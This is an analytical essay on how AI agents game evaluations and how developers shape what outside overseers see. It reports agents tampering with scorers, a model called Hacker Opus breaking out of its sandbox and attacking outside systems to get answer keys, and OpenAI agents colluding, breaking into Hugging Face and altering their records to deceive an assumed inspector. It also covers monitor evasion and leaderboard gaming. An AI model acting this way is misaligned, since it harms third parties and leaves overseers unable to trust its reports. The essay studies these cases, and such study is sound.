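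The comparison with older models is weaker evidence, because newer models differ from them in many ways. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and cheated less often after finding one. This would fit the idea that more capable agents are better at finding ways to game a measure. But the trend didn't hold in creative writing, where GPT-5 cheated in 95 per cent of tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 35 per cent. In protein design, GPT-5 cheated in 5 per cent of tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 70 per cent.

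### How far do models differ?

In December 2026 a second comparison also found large differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports how often AI agents cheated in scenarios across 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent is counted as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary it should respect, or reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's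 Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent.

Four models have results from both projects.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49% (without sycophancy) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

The two tests found different levels of cheating, as expected, since CheatBench plants a temptation in most of its tasks. They rank the models in roughly the same order, which makes it less likely that the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 comes from one team's choice of tasks. Smaller gaps deserve less weight, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's test runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

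Neither comparison shows why the models differ, because the developers use different training tasks, graders and safety training, and release models of different ability. GPT-6 Astra's 47 per cent on CheatBench and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent on Gray Swan's test come from different tests, so the gap between them does not show that OpenAI almost solved the problem in a few months. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the field because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for its public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

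### What else does a model learn when cheating pays?

To study how being rewarded for cheating affects a model, Anthropic researchers gave one hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the study, which Anthropic published in November 2025.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Without being trained to, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary wrongdoers and pretend that it shared its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct by AI systems. After further training with RLHF, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming work.

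Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts an earlier example, in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. The effect didn't appear if the user had explained that the insecure code was for a cybersecurity class, so the model seemed to learn something different from writing the same code when there was an innocent reason for it.

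Anthropic tried a similar remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, in which researchers added an instruction during training saying that cheating was allowed. This greatly reduced the other misconduct, whereas strict warnings against cheating increased it. The theory is that cheating despite a warning teaches a model to defy its instructions, even in tasks far removed from programming, and that permission prevents this because the model is no longer disobeying when it cheats.

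This result is compatible with the basic training rule. A successful cheat earns the same score whether the instructions permit or forbid it, so the weight $r - b$ is the same. But training makes an action more likely in response to the text that came before it, including the instructions, so two models can learn different things from identical cheats with identical rewards.

In CheatBench, telling agents not to cheat usually reduced cheating. This is consistent with the finding above, because CheatBench warned finished models. A warning can change what a finished model does next, but during training it does harm if the grader keeps rewarding the model for ignoring it.

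Anthropic varied the instructions and compared the results, so this is evidence of causation, not just association. The researchers told the model how to cheat, so the study shows what may follow once cheating is rewarded, but not whether a model would discover those methods unaided. The remedy may also hide some of the problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can leave emergent misalignment hidden until particular triggers appear in the context. A model that learned to cheat under one instruction might still misbehave when it sees something similar. Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting when training its Claude models, as a backstop against cheating that it fails to detect.

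### A model that cheats when it sees a grader

In August 2026, Richard Qi and three colleagues at Anthropic reported a larger experiment. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were open to cheating. They wanted to approximate a real training run in which the developer had not tried hard to prevent or detect cheating. They named the model Hacker Opus.

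In simulated hacking tests, Hacker Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, the instructions ruled out any target beyond the test, but the model attacked an outside system even after describing it as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack.

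That comparison rules out the possibility that the model already behaved this way before the training. Something in the training caused the attacks, and the loopholes are the obvious candidate. But the model was also trained for a long time to succeed at graded tasks, which might make a model more single-minded even if every grader were sound. Training a model for equally long in environments without loopholes would help separate the two effects. Qi and colleagues cautiously call cheating in training a plausible risk factor for the real hacking incidents of that summer.

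When no grader was visible, Hacker Opus seemed no worse than an ordinary Claude model. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. Qi and colleagues could get it to comply with the same requests by adding a prompt that said it would be graded and by making the grader clearly visible. They found no signs that the model was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect reward beyond the current task.

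The misconduct of the model in the 2025 study spread to sabotage and deceit until later training confined it to programming. Hacker Opus, by contrast, learned to cheat in many environments but seems to have associated cheating with being graded.

Several people have tried to explain the division. According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Nostalgebraist separates reflexes from goal-seeking. A reflex is something a model does without working it out, such as writing in the style of clickbait, and it carries over from training to everyday use. Goal-seeking involves a plan with several steps, and Nostalgebraist suspects that it stays with the graded tasks where it was useful. The evidence is Nostalgebraist's own experience with two models that have many reported cases of cheating on benchmarks. In daily work with them, Nostalgebraist has seen overconfidence and invented facts, but no elaborate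 attempts to deceive. This is some evidence, although a user is unlikely to notice a successful deception.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the kind of grader matters more. In his view, a model can hack an automatic grader, but it can only flatter a grader with looser criteria or subtly sway its judgement. If models treat people as graders with looser criteria, their misconduct towards people will be subtler. That would fit the evidence that RLHF can reward answers that only look right to human judges.

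Astral Codex Ten describes this as very slightly reassuring, because it suggests that bad habits from automatically graded training might stay within such tasks. How reassuring it is depends on how much real work looks like a graded task. A coding agent at a software company usually has a test suite, and often a reviewer who will accept or reject the result. The agent may have trouble distinguishing that from training.

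In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained on examples of cheating that did little harm became more willing to cheat where it would do serious harm. This suggests that the seriousness of the harm may do little to stop cheating from generalising. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the models had to generalise less than they would from a programming exercise to a real attack.

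### What were the agents in the Hugging Face attack trying to do?

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, but had found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, read what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the three researchers' view of the agents' motive.

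Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, because the software flaw the agents had to exploit didn't allow it. The benchmark's builders had included these tasks by accident. No agent could complete them honestly, so any reward had to come from cheating.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers the exercises asked for. They could have submitted them and stopped, but they had read the benchmark's published description and believed that the scorer would also examine the record of their work and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't set up any such check and that the answers would have passed.

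The agents therefore worked hard to satisfy an inspector that didn't exist. They looked for ways to make it look as if they had obtained the answers properly, and to alter their own records. Some warned newcomers not to look at an answer, because it might show up in the record and give them away. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts, and that its main purpose seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

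The agents responded to what they thought the evaluator could observe. When they believed someone would check their methods, they still cheated, but their aim shifted from getting the answer to making their methods look legitimate. They wrote down plans to make a grader believe something false, which is much closer to deception in the ordinary sense than the behaviour of the agent that conceals its errors only because training happened to reward a log that didn't mention them.

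METR had unusually direct evidence, including the private reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. There was far too much for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The evidence also comes from a single incident with no comparison group. Nobody knows how the agents in the incident would have behaved if every task had been possible, or if they had believed that the scorer looked only at the answers. In the second case, they might have submitted the answers they had and left Hugging Face alone.

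### Do models behave better when they suspect a test?

A model that recognises an evaluation might behave well only while it lasts, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. The term covers two beliefs that can have opposite effects on behaviour. A model may believe that something will score its result, which made Hacker Opus behave worse, or it may suspect that someone is testing its honesty, which ought to make a model that behaves strategically behave better.

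Phan and colleagues compared CheatBench runs in which the agent expressed a suspicion that the task was testing its willingness to cheat with runs in which it didn't. Agents that expressed suspicion cheated at least as often. This counts against the idea that models routinely behave better when they suspect a test, but it is only a correlation. The researchers didn't control which agents became suspicious, and an agent that finds the planted file has both a reason to be suspicious and a chance to cheat. An agent can also suspect a test without writing it down.

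The study of low-harm cheating also tested models that had received no extra training, on tasks where cheating required serious harm and evading oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini cheated on more than half of the tasks, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and three others cheated on fewer than a tenth. The study suggests that evaluation awareness may explain some of the difference. If so, the models that cheated less may be better at recognising an artificial scenario, and not necessarily more honest.

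The same doubt applies to GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8 per cent. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in November 2026. OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, was better in some tests at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. thezvi infers that future versions will always know when someone is testing them, which goes further than what OpenAI reported. But given OpenAI's results, a low cheating rate has at least two possible explanations, and Gray Swan's figure alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

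Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that training might inadvertently teach models to hide evidence of cheating, because evading the monitor can be the most efficient way to earn the reward. CheatBench cites a training run that Anthropic reversed after its agents began to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned. The agents had also learned to satisfy a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, a visible sign of honesty that a model can produce without being any more honest.

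GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently, but METR found its misconduct mildly reassuring because it was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since doing so might have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In its view, testing before release can't determine whether a model has fewer faults or hides them better, and an outside evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

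## Do AI developers also optimise what overseers can see?

AI developers decide how much of their internal systems outside evaluators can see, and they are evaluated too. Customers choose between their models, investors choose between the companies, and regulators check whether the companies keep their promises. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use.

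| What outsiders usually see | What they mostly don't see |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and leaderboard scores of released models | Scores of the versions the developer tried and dropped |
| System cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that developers publish with a model | Exact test conditions, and any bad results that someone toned down or left out |
| Models on sale | Models that only staff use, or that the developer adapted for one customer |
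| Safety frameworks, which say how a developer will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them | How many people do this work, and how managers decide on exceptions |
| Summaries of outside audits | The full reports |

There may be nothing in the right-hand column that reflects badly on a developer. A developer usually ends up with several versions of a model that are good at different tasks, and it can't publish every detail of its security without helping thieves. But a developer that needs to impress outsiders gains more from working on the items in the left-hand column.

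### Decoupling

Sociologists call one possible result *decoupling*. The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan (1977), who described organisations whose formal structure, as displayed to outsiders, no longer matches what they do. Suppose a developer's framework requires a safety committee to approve every release. The committee meets and keeps minutes, but the company has already announced the release date and nobody expects the committee to refuse. An auditor who asks for the minutes will find that the company followed its procedure. Strathern described the same kind of gap when she complained that university audits test how amenable academics are to audit.

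Decoupling doesn't require a plan to mislead, since the committee's founders may have been sincere. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) contrasts it with an even more innocent explanation, *structural secrecy*, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation, specialists see only their own part of the work, so nobody sees how far the whole has departed from its rules. Outsiders then miss problems because insiders miss them too. If structural secrecy were the only cause, good and bad news should go missing about equally often, whereas under decoupling bad news should go missing more often.

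Proving decoupling requires comparing the procedure with the practice, and outsiders can mostly see only the procedure. Research on AI developers has therefore looked at narrower questions that researchers can answer from the public record.

### Private tests and published scores

On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64 per cent of the time. By 2025 the site's ranking of chatbots was the best known.

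Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also sampled live contests between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models, and found 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. A developer could apply best-of-$n$ selection to its own models by comparing the scores of all its versions, releasing the best and leaving the other scores unpublished.

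The winner of such a selection may have been lucky, or visitors may really have preferred it. To estimate the luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that sees both scores can publish the higher one. If the margins of about 21 points are 95 per cent confidence intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average.

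The gain from luck shrinks as new visitors vote on the released model. LMArena calculated that 50 private tests would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough to raise the model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50 to 51.6 per cent, and that this advantage would then shrink to nothing. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested much larger gains, but it is weak evidence. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, and the result depends on how widely they assumed the variants would differ.

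Real differences between versions persist. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find the version people like best. That is reasonable as long as the site's visitors want what other users want.

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training for those visitors. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on a different mix of data, and compared their results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

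| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against a Llama model of similar size more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, didn't improve. LMArena objects that a language model judged the answers and that the experiment used a fixed set of requests rather than the live site. MMLU is also a poor check on whether the answers became more helpful, since a model can learn to explain things better without learning new facts. The experiment shows that a developer with the site's data can tune a model to the site's requests, but not how much of the gain would extend to people who don't use the site.

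Publishing a lucky score fits the definition of gaming, even if the rules allow it, because it raises only measured performance. Choosing the version that visitors prefer may be gaming or good product design, and nobody outside Meta knows why it tested 27 versions.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. They describe the private testing policy as undisclosed, but LMArena says it published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer could take part.

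By September 2025, LMArena's written policy was to mark a newly released model's score as preliminary until it had enough new votes, which deals with lucky scores. LMArena still shared unreleased models' results only with their developers. The blogger Simon Willison had criticised its first reply for ignoring this practice. In his view, letting companies publish only their best result encourages them to game the ranking and hides useful information about how well they are doing.

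### Training towards the test

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without seeing the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, give the example of adding question-and-answer exercises to the text a model first learns from. More subtly, Google and Meta chose the mixture of training text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks.

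They compared 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, by fitting the equation

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy and $C$ is the computing power used in its initial training. $r$ is the score from guessing, and $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. $\theta$ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

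The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 mathematics exercises. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance.

The newer models' original advantage probably came from learning how to take multiple-choice tests, not from leaked test questions. On two other benchmarks, they did no better than the older models until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have done better in either format.

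Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that this kind of training is "not a malpractice", and the innocent explanation is the best one. Practising mathematics may well make a model better at mathematics, and customers get the model as the developer trained it. The scores mislead people who conclude from them that developers of newer models have found a better way to turn computing power into ability. After the extra practice, newer models were only modestly better for the computing power they used. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, and developers have long since moved on to harder tests.

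### Safety scores that rise anyway

A developer may also publish safety scores that would have gone up without any work on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for benchmarks that produce such scores. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score summarising its results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. In the table, 100 per cent means identical rankings and −100 per cent opposite ones, and a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

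| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
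| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Ren and colleagues reason that a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability measures little else, and they found that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. They use *safetywashing* to mean presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

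The Brier score, one of their cases, shows how a reasonable measure can go wrong. It tests whether a model's confidence is justified, and a lower score is better. The score is the sum of a calibration error, which is what people want to know, and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A model that is always 70 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time has no calibration error and scores 0.21. A model that always claims to be certain and is right 90 per cent of the time is overconfident but scores 0.10, which is better. The Brier score is therefore useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model but misleading for comparing models of different ability. On MMLU, it had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for calibration error alone.

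A high correlation isn't evidence of gaming, since a larger model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful. The danger is closer to neglect. If a developer expects its next model to score higher on safety anyway, the score gives it no reason to work specifically on safety.

Companies have used such scores misleadingly. Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind was mistaken to report one part of a bias test as a safety result. The test's designers had included that part only as a comparison for the questions that reveal bias, and scores on it had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies may want to look responsible and researchers may want grants, but they didn't count how often either motive was involved. Their correlations are for 2024 models and could be quite different for later ones.

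### Rewriting the promises

Safety frameworks commit developers to future conduct, so outsiders need to know when a commitment changes. Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, or if it altered who had to act or how much the developer would disclose. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

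Developers had published an account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes.

| What the developer's account did | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not what changed | 134 | 34% |
| Didn't mention it | 118 | 30% |

The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

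Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, so these 230 made up about 48 per cent of all material changes. For example, OpenAI promised in an early framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only an optional clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes did not mention this. Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

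Accounts failed to identify 70 per cent of the weakened commitments but only 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs. Decoupling predicts this pattern, but structural secrecy doesn't. Zhu doesn't infer intent, because the people who write these accounts may be keen to describe the new measures they worked on.

The study compares two versions of a document, so it can't show whether a developer's practice matched either one. The developers didn't hide the changes completely, since anyone with both versions and enough time could find them. But the changes were easy to miss, like the fault on line 9,310 of a long program. It's fair to call this selective description, but that isn't enough to prove gaming.

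The coding is also less independent than it should be. Claude models did the first round and all the reliability checks, Zhu settled the disagreements, and nobody else coded the changes by hand. The models agreed well on what had changed but poorly on whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 items, they put the share of changes that accounts failed to identify at 52 and 55 per cent, against Zhu's 58 per cent. The main finding holds under those checks, but human coders would be a useful addition because Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the twelve developers.

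### What could an auditor contradict?

An auditor with enough access could compare what a developer says with what it does. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, with the auditor taking less on trust at each successive level. The claims in the third column are examples.

| Level | Time and access | A claim the auditor could contradict | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
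| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | "Our model can't help with cyberattacks" | Undisclosed systems, and gaps between documents and practice |
| 2: moderate | Months; samples of training logs, decision records, staff interviews | "We followed our release procedure" | Problems outside the sample, and long-running concealment |
| 3: high | Years; full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | "We have no other major training runs" | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
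| 4: very high | Permanent; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | "We have no hidden system without safeguards" | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

A level 1 auditor largely takes the company's word for how it makes decisions, and would probably accept the minutes of the safety committee that never refuses. An auditor can first detect decoupling at level 2, by interviewing staff about how they make decisions in practice.

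Even an accurate audit can mislead people about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily examine "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". An auditor might correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that staff use internally. The company might also change the product's settings a week later, so the findings no longer apply to the version customers are using.

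Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable, level 2 would be achievable within months, and levels 3 and 4 would take until at least 2027. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows.

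The terms of assessors' access matter as well as its depth. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can influence the timing and scope of these assessments and what the assessors publish. For example, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the rules require developers to show

Two sets of rules already cover changes to safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed.

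Zhu points out that a developer can meet either duty without listing the individual changes. In its justification, a company can explain at length why it needed more flexibility without saying which commitments it loosened. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would do much of this automatically, although it doesn't show which edits matter. In one Anthropic revision that Zhu checked, the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written accounts did not identify two of them. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for its largest.

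Developers' accounts failed to identify 60 per cent of material changes in revisions completed before the California law took effect and 67 per cent afterwards. The comparison covers three pairs of versions before that date and five after it, which is too few to show whether the law made any difference.

These duties concern documents, so they can help a regulator notice that a promise has changed but not find out whether anyone kept it. The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, requiring companies to report serious incidents and monitor their systems after sale.

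### The measurement trap

Any of these requirements could become another target to optimise. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco call this the *measurement trap* in Issues in Science and Technology. They argue that AI evaluation isn't independent of what it evaluates, because the same competition shapes the models, the developers and the tests. A developer can deliberately build a system that behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen did, or a model can learn to do so without anyone asking for it.

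They want overseers to check their own measures in addition to checking developers. An oversight body would watch for signs that a benchmark was failing, such as sudden near-perfect scores, very similar scores among the best systems, or gains that don't appear in real use. Each evaluation framework would expire after a set time unless someone showed that it still measured what it was supposed to. The body would also study why a benchmark had failed before replacing it, since the failure might reveal how developers were adapting.

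Gasser and colleagues cite US rules for AI medical devices as a step in this direction. A company has to submit a plan for how it expects to modify the device and how it will test each modification. Developers of general AI models usually explain changes to their safety frameworks afterwards, if at all.

They also recommend keeping several separate measures, because in a combined score a rise in something else can hide a fall in safety. Separate measures would help a regulator find out what went wrong. But Ridgway's 1956 objection still applies, because a developer facing several measures has to guess how much of one to give up for another.

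Gasser and colleagues overstate their case when they say that measures inevitably decay under pressure. English waiting times were a high-stakes target for years, yet they remained informative enough for researchers to confirm real improvements. Regular checks are worthwhile even if only some measures decay, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will.

### The case for limiting access

Much of the most damaging evidence about AI cheating came from developers. Anthropic published the Hacker Opus experiment, and OpenAI let outside researchers study the attack on Hugging Face. Companies that cared only about appearances would have had good reason to withhold this evidence. But developers chose what to release, so these examples don't show how much remains undisclosed.

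Publicity can also correct bad practices without inspection. After Singh and colleagues published their criticisms, LMArena promised clearer rules on private testing and on how it retires models. A developer that publishes a framework risks similar criticism, and perhaps legal trouble, if it breaks a promise. That risk gives it a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to promise less. Zhu found that developers often removed the numbers from their thresholds when revising them, and a company is less likely to be caught breaking a vague commitment than a precise one.

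Wider access also creates security risks. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. The most serious loss would be a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Each additional person with access to the weights increases the risk of a leak. Auditors who work for several developers might also pass information between rivals, and privacy and export laws limit what some auditors may see.

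Other industries manage similar risks by having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. Companies negotiating a merger let a small, separate team see confidential information. Software can also let an evaluator test a model without copying it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

Under all these arrangements the public sees only a summary and has to trust the auditor, whom the developer often pays. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a separate body, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants who audit companies in the United States, to inspect the auditors. It would have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

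## Does showing the evaluator more reduce the distortion?

Auditors want deeper access to AI companies because they expect to judge better if they see more. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) proved a result of this kind, which economists call the *informativeness principle*. Researchers have used it to test whether firms pay their chief executives efficiently, as *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes.

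### The case for a second signal

In Holmstrom's model, an agent chooses an amount of effort $a$, and effort and luck produce a result $x$, such as the profit from a job. The evaluator sees $x$ but not $a$, and they agree beforehand how the agent's pay will depend on what the evaluator sees. The agent dislikes risk, so pay that depends heavily on luck is an expensive way to encourage effort.

Suppose both sides can also see a second signal $y$, and let $f(x,y;a)$ be the probability of each combination of result and signal when effort is $a$. The signal is *uninformative* if

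$$f(x,y;a) = g(x,y)\,h(x,a)$$

Effort then appears only in the factor that doesn't contain $y$, so anyone who knows $x$ learns nothing more about effort from $y$. Otherwise the signal is *informative*. The principle is that a signal allows a contract that is strictly better for both sides if and only if it is informative.

For a coding agent, $x$ might be what the shop earns from the log-in program and $y$ a reviewer's mark for the code. The mark adds information if the reviewer reads the code, even carelessly, but not if they base it only on the shop's earnings. Suppose the result equals effort plus noise with a variance of 1, effort $a$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$, and the agent's dislike of risk is $r = 1$. The best contract that pays a fixed rate for each unit of the result produces a joint gain of 0.25. If the reviewer's mark equals effort plus independent noise with a variance of 4, paying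 for both signals in the right proportions raises the gain to about 0.28. If that variance were 100, using the mark would raise the gain by only half a per cent. Holmstrom points out that the principle doesn't determine how much a signal is worth, and that an informative signal may be useless if the parties can use only simple kinds of contract.

The principle is about risk, not distortion, because this evaluator already sees the result they care about. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the evaluator gains nothing from monitoring its actions, as Harris and Raviv (1979) showed. When the evaluator can't see the true result, an extra signal can be valuable because it brings the measure closer to what the user wants, as the security scan did in the earlier example. In either case, an evaluator who can fix the rule in advance can't lose from a free signal, since the rule can give it no weight.

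### When seeing the action makes things worse

Some evaluators can't commit to ignoring what they see. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) studied an agent who only wants to seem competent, such as an expert hoping to keep a job.

This story uses the numbers from Prat's example. A security analyst has to say whether an alarm is a real attack. Half of alarms are real, and half of analysts are good. Good analysts recognise every real attack but can only guess when the alarm is false, while bad analysts always guess. Analysts don't know which kind they are. If the manager later learns only whether the verdict was right, analysts do best by saying what they think, and they are right five times in eight.

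Now suppose that the manager also sees the verdict. If analysts were still reporting honestly, the manager would put the chance that an analyst is good at these values:

| Verdict | The attack was real | The alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| "Attack" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "False alarm" | 0 | 1/2 |

Saying "attack" never makes an analyst look worse and sometimes makes them look better, so every analyst says it regardless of the evidence. The verdicts are then right only half the time, and the manager learns nothing about which analysts are good.

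This happens only if one verdict is much better evidence of ability than the other. If good analysts also recognised at least three quarters of false alarms, seeing the verdicts would not change them and would help the manager identify good analysts. The risk of being proved wrong also discourages conformity. Prat shows that the evaluator can safely see more of the action when its consequences are more likely to become known. However, *Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, finds that seeing the consequences can leave the evaluator worse off when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

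Prat mentions, as suggestive evidence, that American pension funds, whose investors question managers about their strategy, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns. The two kinds of fund differ in many other ways, so this is weak support.

### Which model fits AI?

| | Informativeness principle | Prat's model | AI training | Oversight of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
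| What the agent is after | Pay, with little effort or risk | A reputation for ability | A high average score | Sales, investment and a good name |
| Can the evaluator fix the rule in advance? | Yes | No | Yes with a program as grader, hardly with a human judge | Partly, through laws and contracts |
| Does the evaluator see the result that matters? | Yes | Yes, in the main version | Often not | Often late |

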